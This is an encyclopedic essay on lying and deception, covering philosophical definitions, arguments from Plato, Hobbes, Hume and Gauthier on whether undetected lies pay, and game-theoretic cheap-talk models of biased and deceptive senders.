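# Lying and its detection in people and artificial agents

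## What counts as lying and as deceiving

Lying is, roughly, saying something one believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. Deception is broader. A person can deceive by packing a suitcase in plain view to suggest a trip (Kant's example, meant to catch a thief), by keeping quiet, or by telling a truth chosen to mislead. Philosophers since Augustine have tried to define both precisely. Economists ask when people gain by lying, psychologists how well people detect lies, and biologists how false signals persist among animals. Tax offices and developers of AI systems have practical reasons to ask these questions. These fields use the words differently, so some of their apparent disagreements about lying are disagreements about which acts count as lies.

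### The traditional definition

*The Definition of Lying and Deception* (James Edwin Mahon, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the four conditions of the most widely accepted definition of lying: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

A statement must be made with conventional signs, such as words, a nod, Morse code or semaphore, so faking a limp or wearing a wedding ring while unmarried is not a statement. Silence normally isn't one either, but it can be where everyone understands it as an answer. In the California case *People v. Meza* (1987), a prospective juror kept his hand down when he should have raised it in reply to questions, and the court treated this as a "no" and as perjury.

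The second condition is that the speaker believes the statement is false, whether or not it is. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards interrogate a condemned prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is hiding in the cemetery. Gris is in fact in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there. On the traditional definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true and he deceived nobody about where Gris was. Someone who passes on a falsehood in good faith has not lied. Ordinary usage seems to agree. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) describes a study by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight short stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker thought it false, and whether she meant to deceive. The four stories that readers most often classed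 as lies were those in which the speaker thought the statement false.

On the traditional definition, someone who deceives by saying something true has not lied. For example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such a misleading truth a palter. Webber (2013) argues in *Liar!* that the distinction between lying and misleading is worth keeping, because the two damage a speaker's credibility in different ways and lying deserves the harsher verdict. *Is Lying Bound to Commitment?*, a preregistered study of 300 people, found that ordinary speakers are less strict. Participants thought it possible to lie by implication, or even by an act without words.

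Under the addressee condition, a speaker cannot lie to an eavesdropper. For example, Mickey and Danny believe that the FBI has tapped their telephone, and Mickey says "The pick-up is at midnight tomorrow" to deceive the agents. He does not lie to them, because he is not addressing them. Critics find this hard to accept, and some definitions extend the audience to anyone the speaker believes to be listening.

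The standard test case for the intention to deceive is a servant who tells an unwelcome caller, "Madam is not at home." The servant is lying if he wants the caller to think the house is empty, but not if he expects the caller to understand the words as a polite code for an inconvenient moment.

A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but "deceive" is a success verb, like "persuade", so an attempt that produces no false belief doesn't count as deceiving. Most philosophers add that the deceiver must act intentionally. A minority, including Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, allow unintentional deception, which is the notion that biologists need. Philosophers also disagree about whether keeping someone from learning a truth is deception or merely leaves them ignorant.

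### Bald-faced lies

The fourth condition is the most disputed. Thomas Carson describes a student caught cheating who knows that the dean punishes only those who confess. The student says "I didn't cheat," with no hope that the dean will believe it. In a companion case, a witness who fears the defendant's associates denies under oath having seen what everyone in the courtroom knows he saw. Philosophers call these statements bald-faced lies. If they are lies, then lying does not require an intention to deceive.

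Carson, Roy Sorensen, Don Fallis and Andreas Stokke all count bald-faced lies as lies, so each needs something other than an intention to deceive to separate lying from joking or irony. Carson says the liar warrants the truth of his statement, meaning that he speaks in a setting where speaking amounts to guaranteeing that what he says is true. Sorensen requires an assertion, meaning words that someone with no other evidence might believe. Fallis says the liar intends to communicate something he believes false. Stokke says the liar proposes a falsehood as common ground, which is what all parties accept for the purposes of the conversation, whether or not they believe it.

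Mahon, whose own definition keeps an intention to deceive, doubts that these substitutes give the result their proposers want. Carson says that a warrant invites the hearer to rely on the statement, but a student who knows that the dean knows the truth is hardly inviting the dean to rely on it. Stokke's common ground can include open pretence. For example, two party guests may go along with calling a drink a martini, though both know it is not one, to pick out the man holding it. If going along with a pretence is enough for common ground, then adding a falsehood to it is not enough to assert anything, and if common ground requires more, the student may not be seeking it.

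Lackey (2013) accepts that some liars don't intend to deceive their hearer, but holds that every liar intends to *be deceptive*, which she takes to include concealing information. Fallis (2015) replies that bald-faced lies are not deceptive in any plausible sense. In *Don't be deceived*, Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska (2023) defend the view that lying requires an intention to deceive. They suggest that the student is addressing the university department as well as the dean. The department's rule is to officially consider the student guilty if he confesses and not guilty otherwise, so he means to deceive the department, and he succeeds. This assumes that a department has beliefs, which many philosophers of group belief would accept. Even then, as *Bald-faced lying to institutions* objects, the argument supports only the claim that some bald-faced liars mean to deceive.

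Surveys have not settled whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska cite work by Jörg Meibauer whose participants judged every bald-faced case to be both a lie and deceptive, which fits the traditional view. Krstić and Wiegmann, in *Bald-Faced Lies, Blushing, and Noses that Grow*, tested cases in which a blush gives the speaker away, and most participants judged that the speaker lied without intending to deceive. The reply is that a speaker who wants her blush to reveal the truth is doing something closer to irony than to lying.

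Whether lying must involve deception matters partly for moral reasons. If lying is wrong because it deceives, we need another explanation of what is wrong with a lie that deceives nobody, which is why Lackey calls the separation of lying from deceiving "an unhappy divorce". Sorensen accepts that bald-faced lies are not bad in themselves. The question also matters in law. Under the United Kingdom's Perjury Act of 1911, a sworn witness is guilty if he wilfully makes a material statement that he knows to be false or does not believe to be true, whether or not anyone believes it. But Jessica Keiser has argued that the frightened witness asserts nothing and is only making a move in a courtroom game. Rudnicki and Odrowąż-Sypniewska answer that it would then be unclear whether he could be guilty of perjury.

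The student's case also shows that a lie can benefit the liar even after it is detected, because detecting a lie and punishing the liar are separate steps. The dean already knows the student is lying, but the lie still works because his policy gives weight to a confession and none to what he knows.

### Lie, deception and damage in a model

Sobel avoids the dispute by leaving intention out of the definition of a lie. His model has a *sender*, who knows the true state of affairs θ and sends a message m, and a *receiver*, who hears the message, forms beliefs and makes a decision y. Some messages have an accepted meaning of the form "the state is in the set A". The definitions below are his, except that they leave out a further action the sender may take.

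- A message is a **lie** in state θ if its accepted meaning is "the state is in A" and θ ∉ A. If θ ∈ A the message is true, and it is the whole truth if A contains nothing but θ.
- A message m is **deceptive** in state θ if the sender could have sent another message n that would have left the receiver nearer the truth. Write μ(· | m) for the probabilities that the receiver gives to the various states after hearing m. Then m is deceptive if μ(· | m) = p·μ(· | n) + (1 − p)·ρ for some p with 0 ≤ p < 1, where μ(θ | n) > 0 and ρ is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all. The message has, in effect, mixed some pure error into what the receiver could have believed.
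- A message m is **damaging** in state θ if U(θ, y(m)) < U(θ, y(n)) for some other available message n, where y(m) is the decision that the receiver makes after hearing m and U is the receiver's payoff.

Whether a statement is a lie therefore depends only on its words and the facts. Whether it deceives depends on what the receiver comes to believe, and whether it causes damage depends on what the receiver then does. This definition of a lie is crude because it counts ironic statements as lies. But an observer can apply it without guessing at motives, and experimenters commonly count lies the same way, by comparing the message with the actual state of the world.

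A seller can lie without deceiving anyone. Suppose each car on a used-car lot will last one, two or three more years, with equal chances, and the seller knows which. Sellers customarily add a year, so they call a one-year car "two years" and a two-year car "three years". They call a three-year car "a gem", a phrase with no accepted meaning in years. A seller who calls a one-year car "two years" is lying, but a buyer who knows the custom concludes, correctly and with certainty, that the car has one year left. Sobel's own examples are inflated sales talk and letters of recommendation that everyone discounts, usually called puffery.

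On a second lot, sellers never say anything false. The owner of a car that will last one year truthfully tells the buyer that it will last "between one and three years". A buyer who takes this at face value gives each lifespan a probability of one third, whereas hearing "one year" would have made him certain of the truth. In the formula, n is "one year", p is 1/3, and ρ assigns probability 1/2 each to two years and three years. The message is therefore deceptive but not a lie. If a year of driving is worth $1,000 to him and the price is $1,500, he expects $2,000 of use, buys the car and loses $500. The message is also damaging, because if he had heard "one year" he would not have bought the car and would have lost nothing.

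The custom of adding one year on the first lot is not an equilibrium if messages cost nothing to send and nobody can check them. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs, and the owner of a one-year car would gain by saying "three years". In a model by Navin Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani, which Sobel discusses, a *lying cost* holds her back. This is a loss that the sender bears for lying itself, and it grows with the distance between the message and the truth. Senders can then exaggerate while receivers correct for it and learn the state exactly.

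Deception can also persist in equilibrium. Sobel takes an example from Kristóf Madarász in which the state is high or low with equal chances and the sender gains B by reporting "high". The receiver can pay for an audit that reveals the state, and a sender caught lying pays a penalty P, larger than B. Let q be the *detection probability*, the chance that a lie is caught. A sender in the low state expects B − qP from lying and nothing from honesty, so she does better by lying whenever q is below B/P. With a gain of 1 and a penalty of 4, the threshold is one in four. In equilibrium the low-state sender lies some of the time, which is rational only if q equals the threshold. The receiver knows how often "high" is false and discounts it accordingly, so his beliefs are right on average, but he is still deceived whenever he doesn't audit a false report.

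### Checking the claim and reading the speaker

An audit is one way of *checking the claim*, which means comparing what the sender said with evidence she does not control. The alternative is *reading the speaker*, which means judging truthfulness from her behaviour, her body or, in a machine, its internal states. Vladimir Krstić, in *Lying, Tell-Tale Signs, and Intending to Deceive* (2021), finds a similar division among bald-faced lies. Common knowledge gives away some of them, and a sign such as a blush gives away others.

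According to Paul Faulkner, a liar wants her audience to accept a claim because she tells it, not because of independent evidence. Checking the claim independently therefore removes the reliance on her word that the lie depends on. A receiver who studies her face instead still has only the speaker to go on, and assumes that liars give off some sign that honest people do not.

The two methods also fail on different cases. Checking compares a statement with the facts, so it would have cleared Ibbieta, who lied, and it would flag people who are honestly mistaken. Reading is meant to detect a gap between what people say and what they believe, and a perfect reader would judge both cases correctly. An imperfect reader may mistake fear for guilt and accuse people who are telling the truth. The share of true statements that a method wrongly flags as lies is its *false alarm rate*. Mary's answer about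 Valentino passes any check of its wording, and only someone who thinks to ask where she was last night will find her out. A liar can rehearse her manner, but she has no such control over a bank record that somebody else keeps. Checking works only if such a record exists and is worth the trouble of looking up.

### Kinds of evidence

Lies that nobody catches are usually not recorded as lies, which makes it hard to study when lying benefits the liar and how lies are discovered. Philosophers can argue about what a liar risks and whether he has reason to regret lying, but they cannot establish by argument how many liars get away with it. Game theorists replace the missing data with assumed payoffs and an assumed probability of detection. Their models give exact predictions, which apply to real agents only to the extent that those agents have the assumed payoffs. Biologists can observe a false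 signal changing another animal's behavior, but they cannot ask the animal that sent the signal what it meant by it.

Laboratory experiments on people come closest to counting every lie, because the experimenter knows the true state or at least its probability. However, the lies are mostly for small sums, and the liars know they are being studied. Fraud files and tax records concern real money, but exposed frauds are a sample of the lies that failed, and learning much about the others takes random audits or a change in who gets checked. With language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, researchers can run the same situation thousands of times and inspect the internal states behind each answer. Records of incidents outside the laboratory, like fraud files, contain only what somebody noticed. Whether a model's internal states amount to beliefs, and so whether a machine can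 lie in the sense that Ibbieta did, is a separate dispute.

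## Philosophers on whether an undetected lie pays

In the audit example, lying pays whenever the detection probability q is below B/P, the gain divided by the penalty. If q is zero, any gain is enough. Philosophers since Plato have argued about whether the liar would then have any reason, from his own point of view, not to lie. The best-known versions of this question are about injustice in general, including theft and broken agreements. All of them involve lying, because the wrongdoer has to hide what he did or has made a promise he does not mean to keep.

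### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In Plato's *Republic*, a character called Glaucon reports a common view that doing injustice is good and suffering it is bad, but that the harm of suffering it outweighs the benefit of doing it. On this view, people who cannot do injustice without suffering it agree on laws as a compromise. To test whether anyone values justice for itself, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a gold ring that makes him invisible, then seduces the queen, kills the king and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would behave no better. He adds that if the man did, onlookers would think him "a most wretched idiot", though they would praise him to one another's faces for fear of suffering injustice themselves.

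In Plato's dialogue, Glaucon then sets Socrates a harder test. He imagines an unjust man who deceives so well that everybody thinks him just, and a just man whom everybody thinks unjust and whom his neighbours torture and kill. Socrates has to show that the just man is happier. Glaucon does not himself believe that the unjust man is happier, but he can't see what is wrong with that view.

In his reply, which takes up much of the rest of the work, Socrates divides the soul into reason, spirit and appetite. He says that justice is the condition in which each part does its own job, and he compares it to health in the body. In an unjust person the appetites have taken over. Late in the dialogue, Socrates argues that escaping detection makes things worse for the wrongdoer, because punishment might have tamed the worst part of him. Socrates brings back the ordinary rewards of honesty only after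 this, when he adds that most clever wrongdoers get caught in the end.

Plato's reply applies even to a lie that is certain to stay secret, because the lie damages the liar's soul whether or not anyone finds out. It is harder to show that a particular lie goes with a disordered soul. The philosopher David Sachs objected in 1963 that Plato shows at most that an orderly soul is good to have, not that people with orderly souls never cheat. Plato himself allows the rulers of his ideal city, who are supposed to have its best-ordered souls, to lie for the city's good. So it is hard to see why one profitable lie must harm a calm and self-controlled liar.

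Thomas Hobbes addresses this question in *Leviathan* (1651), in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. For Hobbes, justice is keeping valid covenants, and covenants are valid only where some power can enforce them. A character he calls the Foole says that justice does not exist, and that it is reasonable to keep or break a covenant, whichever brings more benefit. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive without allies. Someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive his allies can stay among them only if they fail to notice that he thinks this way, and he cannot reasonably count on that. If he does benefit from breaking a covenant, he does so by luck, and the decision was still unreasonable.

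Hobbes lowers the threshold by making the penalty P very large. If losing one's allies does a hundred times as much harm as the breach does good, the breach is worthwhile only when q, the chance of detection, is below one in a hundred, and few people can be that sure of escaping detection. This is a good argument about ordinary risk, but when q is zero the size of the penalty makes no difference. Hobbes's only answer to that case is to deny that anyone is entitled to believe he is in it. His reply also works better against a fool who announces his opinion than against one who keeps it to himself, and Hobbes's Foole says it "in his heart" and only sometimes aloud.

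David Hume, in the *Conclusion* of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), sets out to show that every moral duty is also in a person's own interest. He admits that justice may be an exception. A "sensible knave" may see that society depends on honesty in general, but that one dishonest act can add a good deal to his fortune without doing society much damage. So he follows the general rule of honesty and takes advantage of all the exceptions.

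Part of Hume's answer is again about risk: knaves who plan to cheat in moderation give in to a large temptation and lose their reputation for good. For the knave who is never caught, he appeals to conscience. An honest person values peace of mind and a satisfactory review of her own conduct, and the successful knave has given these up for "worthless toys and gewgaws". This loss is a lying cost in the sense of the previous section. If the cost is L, an undetected lie is worth telling only when B is greater than L, and Hume thinks that for decent people no profit is large enough. But he concedes that a man who feels no reluctance at villainy has lost a considerable motive to virtue, and that it would be hard to find an answer that convinces him.

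### Honesty that other people can partly see

David Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), tries to answer the Foole without relying on conscience. He uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two agents does better by breaking an agreement whatever the other does, yet both do better if both keep it than if both break it. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, lists truth-telling among the practices that can have this structure. Gauthier asks which kind of agent is better off, rather than which act is more beneficial. A *straightforward maximiser* (a dishonest agent, for short) keeps an agreement only when keeping it benefits her. A *constrained maximiser* (an honest agent) keeps agreements with those she expects to do the same, even when she could gain by cheating them, and protects herself against everyone else.

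If everyone could see everyone else's character, honesty would clearly pay. Honest agents would cooperate with each other, and nobody would make an agreement with a dishonest one. But agents as transparent as that could not tell a successful lie in the first place. Gauthier therefore turns to *translucent* agents, whose character others can judge by something better than guesswork, though not with certainty. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation. The payoffs, from best to worst, are:

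- 1 for exploiting an honest agent;
- u'' for cooperating;
- u' when the two do not cooperate;
- 0 for the victim of exploitation.

The result depends on three probabilities. Two honest agents recognise each other, and so cooperate, with probability p. A dishonest agent exploits an honest one when they meet with probability q' (Gauthier writes q, but here q is the detection probability). The share of honest agents in the population is r.

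An honest agent gets u' unless something better or worse happens. With probability rp she meets another honest agent and they recognise each other, which gains her u'' − u'. With probability (1 − r)q' she meets a dishonest agent who exploits her, and she loses u'. Her expected payoff is

u' + rp(u'' − u') − (1 − r)q'u'.

A dishonest agent also gets u' unless he exploits an honest agent, which happens with probability rq' and gains him 1 − u'. He expects

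u' + rq'(1 − u').

Honesty pays better when the first expression is larger than the second. Cancelling u' and dividing by rq'(u'' − u') gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q' > (1 − u')/(u'' − u') + (1 − r)u'/[r(u'' − u')].

Suppose that u'' = 2/3, u' = 1/3 and half the population is honest. The first term on the right is then 2 and the second is 1, so honest agents must be more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall victim to a dishonest agent they meet. If p is 0.6 and q' is 0.1, an honest agent's expected utility is about 0.42 and a dishonest agent's is about 0.37. If q' rises to 0.3, these become about 0.38 and 0.43.

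The first term is always greater than 1, because exploiting someone gains more than cooperating with them. So p has to be larger than q' however many honest people there are, and honesty is never the better strategy where people cannot tell honest and dishonest agents apart. With these payoffs the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r, so p/q' must exceed about 2.1 in a population that is nine-tenths honest and 11 in one that is one-tenth honest.

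The condition limits how often people can misjudge each other's honesty. Suppose that an honest agent spots a dishonest partner with probability q and wrongly suspects an honest one with probability f, that dishonest agents exploit everyone who trusts them, and that two honest agents cooperate only if neither suspects the other. Then two honest agents cooperate with probability p = (1 − f)², and a dishonest agent exploits an honest one with probability q' = 1 − q. If f is 0.1, p is 0.81, so in the half-honest population q' must be below 0.27 and honest agents must spot more than 73% of dishonest ones. This is a demanding requirement, because people in experiments do little better than chance at telling liars from truth-tellers. Gauthier could answer that participants in these experiments judge single statements by strangers, while people usually judge a partner's character over a longer acquaintance.

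Gauthier's argument can answer the case of Gyges' ring. The ring prevents anyone from checking what its owner does, but it does not hide his character. If his friends can tell from his manner that he would cheat when nobody was looking, they will keep him out of their agreements, and he will lose out because of his character even if no one ever detects a lie. But this answer fails in Glaucon's second case, the unjust man with a perfect reputation, because other people believe he is just.

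### Why not just appear honest?

The main objection to Gauthier is that an agent would do better still by being dishonest and looking honest. In the half-honest population, a perfect faker exploits every honest agent he meets and has an expected utility of 2/3. An honest agent can expect at most 1/2, and only if the others always recognise her and she always recognises the cheats. So a rational agent free to choose a character would choose the faker's, if it were available. Gauthier leaves this option out because he compares only two dispositions and treats p and q' as fixed.

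Gauthier replies that honest people can and should get better at detecting insincerity. As Esmaeili reports the argument, constraint can look irrational to someone who has neglected this ability, but the irrationality lies in the neglect. This is reasonable advice, but fakers have just as much reason to practise, and in the example they have more. A small fall in q' benefits an honest agent half as much as an equal rise benefits a dishonest one, because the honest agent loses 1/3 when cheated and the dishonest one gains 2/3 when he succeeds. We can't tell from the model which side improves faster.

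The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), argues that honesty is hard to fake because emotions produce signs that are hard to control. People blush, their voices change, and most people can't deliberately move some of the facial muscles that show grief or real pleasure. Someone who feels no guilt at the thought of cheating therefore has trouble imitating the signs of it. On this view, a person has to actually mind cheating to look honest, and can't acquire the look just because it would be useful. Biologists similarly explain the relative rarity of dishonest signals in nature by saying that faking is difficult or reduces the faker's fitness.

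Frank expects a population to settle at a mixture of honest people and cheats. Watching people closely takes effort, and when almost everyone is honest the effort isn't worth it, so cheats do well and their numbers grow. Once there are enough of them, scrutiny becomes worth the effort again and holds them back. This result is more modest than Gauthier's, and I think more believable, because it needs only that some people can read some of the signs when they bother to look.

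Capraro and Halpern (2016) build the same idea into a formal model of cooperation. A player who considers switching from cooperation to defection allows for some chance that the other player will notice, perhaps by sensing guilt, and will switch too. Capraro and Halpern mention enlarged pupils and poker players' involuntary "tells" as examples of such signs. The player's choice depends on whether she *believes* she is translucent in this way. People who overestimate how much their faces reveal would therefore lie less than they could get away with.

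A further difficulty is that the benefits of an honest character may not give someone reason to be honest on every occasion. Frank calls a chance to cheat with no risk of discovery a "golden opportunity". His honest person passes these up, and each time she forgoes a gain. Her character benefits her by winning her partners, but by the time she faces the golden opportunity she already has them. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier holds that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. Many critics reject this inference. Someone can benefit greatly from being the sort of person who would never tell a certain lie, but it doesn't follow that telling the lie now would be a mistake.

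The step is easier for an agent that cannot change its mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes work by Peter Danielson in which the players are computer programs that can read and run one another. Danielson built an approximation to constrained maximisation that cooperates with copies of itself and defects against programs that always defect. Its "intention" is its code, so a program that has read the code does not have to allow for a later change of intention. Even here, Gauthier's constrained maximiser does not do best, because another of Danielson's programs does equally well against these opponents and better against programs that cooperate unconditionally, which it exploits.

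The choice of character also depends on what everyone else chooses. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning fits only a single rational actor who joins a population that simply follows rules. If everybody is choosing, r depends on their choices. With the payoffs above, if p is five times q', honesty pays when 1 + 1/r is below 5, which means when more than a quarter of the population is honest. People who want to do well therefore have reason to become honest when the honest share is above a quarter and dishonest when it is below. The same rational agents could end up honest or dishonest, depending on how many were honest at the start.

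### Whether lying depends on general truthfulness

Another argument starts from the liar's need to be believed. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant imagines a man in need of money who borrows it by promising to repay, knowing that he never will. Kant asks whether the man could will that everyone in need act on the same principle. Kant answers that he could not, because nobody would then believe such promises, and his plan works only if somebody believes him.

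This argument shows only that lying would fail if everyone did it. Suppose a lender hands over $100 and is due $110 back. She at least breaks even as long as no more than one borrower in eleven is lying. If every borrower lied, she would stop lending, and lying would no longer get anyone a loan. But if one borrower in a hundred lies, she goes on lending, and that borrower keeps the $100. The loss falls on the lender, or on the honest borrowers if she raises her rates to cover it. The liar depends on the others' honesty and contributes nothing to it, which may explain what is wrong with his conduct but is no reason to expect it to fail.

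Earlier in the same book, Kant makes two points that Hume's knave would accept. He grants that departing from a policy of honest promises can sometimes be very advantageous, although keeping to it is safer. He also observes that wrongdoers do not want their principle to become a universal law. They want everyone else to follow the opposite principle while they make an exception for themselves.

David Lewis argues in *Convention* (1969) and "Languages and Language" (1975) that even the meanings of words depend on general truthfulness. On his account, a population uses a given language when it has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. People are truthful in a language when they try not to say anything untrue in it, and trusting when they expect the same of others and so tend to believe them. A convention is, roughly, a regularity that people follow because they expect others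 to follow it, when some other regularity would have served as well. The alternatives to truthfulness in English are truthfulness in French or in some language that nobody speaks.

If everybody lied, nobody could use words to deceive. If people departed from the truth in a fixed way, listeners would learn the pattern and the words would change their meaning. On the used-car lot where every seller adds a year, one could say that the sellers are speaking truthfully in a language in which "two years" means one, although Sobel counts them as liars. If people said false things at random, their words would stop carrying information.

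But Lewis's full definition of a convention in the 1969 book requires only that *almost* everyone conforms in *almost* every case. It also requires that nearly everyone wants any further person to conform, given that most people do. Speakers plausibly have that preference when they and their listeners both want the listener to know the truth. Someone who wants the listener to be wrong on this occasion does not have it. The convention can survive some such people, and they can succeed only while it survives. A liar who will deal with the same listeners again has a reason for restraint, because he may lose their trust, but a stranger who tells one lie while passing through town can rely on the truthfulness of those who spoke before him.

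## Models of lying when claims cannot be checked

Economists model claims that cannot be checked as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver cannot verify before acting. In the basic model, the receiver knows the sender's motives and works out what a sender with those motives would say. A stranger passing through town can lie successfully because his listeners have no particular reason to doubt him. If they knew what he stood to gain, they could allow for it, even without being able to check his claims.

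### A sender with a known bias

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the basic model. A sender knows the state θ, a number between 0 and 1, and sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses an action y. The receiver wants y to equal θ, but the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, θ might be the right budget for a public project, and the sender an official who wants to spend somewhat more. The official doesn't want unlimited spending, so the two have some interests in common.

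In the version that is easiest to calculate, every value of θ is equally likely, the receiver's loss is (y − θ)², and the sender's loss is (y − θ − b)². Both know b, which is 0.1 in this example.

If the receiver believed every report, the official would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. A receiver who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, but the official would then overstate by 0.2. However much the receiver subtracts, the official can add that amount plus another 0.1. The official therefore cannot report exact figures and be believed.

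She can be believed if she is vague. Suppose there are only two messages, "below c" and "above c". A receiver who believes them chooses the midpoint of the range he hears, which is c/2 or (1 + c)/2. The sender prefers whichever of these actions is closer to θ + b. For both messages to be credible, she must prefer to say "below c" whenever that is true and "above c" whenever that is true. So when θ is exactly c she must be indifferent, which means that her ideal action, c + b, lies halfway between the two actions on offer:

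c + b = ½[c/2 + (1 + c)/2] = 1/4 + c/2.

Solving for c gives

c = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3. The receiver chooses 0.15 when he hears "below 0.3" and 0.65 when he hears "above 0.3". If the true state is 0.25, the sender wants him to choose 0.35. If she lied, he would choose 0.65, which is further from 0.35 than 0.15 is, so she tells the truth.

A third message would not be believed. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, shows that in this version of the model, each range must generally be 4b longer than the one below it. With b = 0.1, three ranges would have lengths L, L + 0.4 and L + 0.8, which add up to more than 1 even if L is zero, so they do not fit. A smaller bias allows more detail. Three messages are possible when b is below 1/12, and seven when b is 0.01.

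As the bias grows, the cut moves down, and it reaches zero at b = 1/4. A sender with that bias would not admit to a low state even if the state were zero, because she would want an action of 0.25, and 0 and 0.5 are equally far from it. When the bias is 1/4 or more, the receiver ignores her message and always chooses 0.5, as he would have without hearing from her.

The receiver is never fooled on average. The states in which he hears "above 0.3" average 0.65, and he chooses 0.65. His average action over all states is 0.5, the same as if he always knew the truth, so the sender's bias does not get her a higher action on average. Her bias does reduce the information he receives, which increases the expected losses of both. The receiver's expected loss is about 0.031 with two messages and 0.083 with none, and it would be zero if he knew the state. The sender's expected loss is always 0.01 higher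 than his, so with two messages she loses about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if she were unable to lie.

Crawford and Sobel proved that, for a wide class of preferences, the sender in every equilibrium in effect reports only the range that contains the state. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected mistakes in the proof, but the result stands. There can be just one range, in which case the receiver learns nothing from the message. If the receiver ignores every message, the sender has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if she doesn't, he is right to ignore them. This "babbling" equilibrium exists even when their interests coincide.

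Wolitzky describes a test by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel that gives some reason to expect a better equilibrium than babbling, in which the receiver ignores the sender. An equilibrium fails the test if a sender in the lowest state would gain from being able to prove it. With b = 0.1, this sender wants an action of 0.1. Under babbling she gets 0.5, and proof would get her 0, which is closer to 0.1, so babbling fails. In the equilibrium with two messages she already gets 0.15, which is closer to 0.1 than 0 is, so that equilibrium passes.

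Whether a sender in this model is lying depends on the words she uses. Sobel points out that senders can produce any of these outcomes by being truthful but vague, or by lying in a customary way that receivers understand, like the used-car sellers who add a year. The model therefore predicts how much a receiver can learn from a biased sender, but not how many of the sender's statements are false.

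Less information is lost in some similar cases. If only a few states are possible, the sender may be unable to exaggerate slightly. Suppose the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the bias is again 0.1. A sender in state 0 wants an action of 0.1. Telling the truth leads to an action 0.1 too low, while claiming 1/4, if believed, leads to one 0.15 too high, so complete honesty is an equilibrium.

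A sender whose claims about quality are not credible may still be able to make credible comparisons. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh, a seller wants a buyer to buy either one of her two goods. The buyer's values for each good and for buying nothing are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. He has no reason to believe her if she says that both goods are excellent, but she can credibly say which is better because she gains the same from either sale. Her recommendation raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also makes the buyer better off. The result may be fragile, because a seller who privately earned slightly more on one good might recommend it even when the other was better for the buyer.

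### Receivers who can be fooled

Many people believe biased advisers, so the model needs an addition before lies can fool anyone on average. The simplest is a group of receivers who take messages literally. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, consider a financial analyst who addresses a whole market and cares about its average response. A share α of investors is credulous, and the others understand her incentives.

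If the true state is θ and she reports m, credulous investors act on m. The others know how much she exaggerates, so they work out θ and act on that. The average action is αm + (1 − α)θ, and she wants it to be θ + b. She gets this by reporting

m = θ + b/α.

With b = 0.1 and one investor in five credulous, the analyst overstates by 0.5. The credulous investors are wrong by 0.5 and the sophisticated ones are exactly right, so the average response is 0.1 too high, as she wants. If only one investor in fifty is credulous, she overstates by 5. The rarer credulous investors are, the more each is deceived, and the analyst gets the average response she wants whatever their number. The sophisticated investors learn more than they could in Crawford and Sobel's model. The analyst will not exaggerate further to fool them, because that would push the credulous investors too far.

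This result depends on her claims having no upper limit, which is plausible for a share price forecast but not for a rating on a five-point scale. An exaggeration fifty times as large as the bias might also make a credulous investor suspicious. Kartik and colleagues allow for cautious investors who believe only part of what they hear, and in that case the analyst exaggerates more to compensate.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, a bank's conflict of interest only makes its advice less useful, so the bank has its own reasons to separate its research department from its investment business. In the model where some clients are credulous, the bank gains by deceiving them and may not separate the two unless the law requires it.

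Receivers can also be fooled when they misjudge how the sender thinks. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford, 2003) starts from the Allied invasion of France in 1944. The Allies placed a dummy army in the Thames estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais, and then landed in Normandy. In the simplified payoffs of *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, the Allies gain 2 from attacking an undefended Calais and 1 from attacking an undefended Normandy, and lose 1 if they attack where the Germans are waiting. Whatever one side gains, the other loses. In equilibrium the Germans should ignore the dummy army. If they could learn anything useful from it, acting on it would hurt the Allies, who would have done better not to build it.

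Crawford instead supposes that many people reason only a few steps beyond the literal meaning of a message. The simplest receiver believes the message. A sender who expects to be believed will lie, and a receiver who expects a lie will do the opposite of what the message suggests. A sender who expects the receiver to do the opposite will tell the truth to mislead them. If most people reason like this, a fully rational sender chooses the message that deceives the most common kind of receiver.

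The model can also explain why the Allies used their deception to win the less valuable target. A simple liar would announce Normandy and attack Calais, while someone attempting a double bluff would announce Calais and attack it. Both would expect to find Calais undefended. A rational defender who expects to face one of these opponents therefore protects Calais, whatever he hears. A rational attacker can foresee this, so she attacks Normandy.

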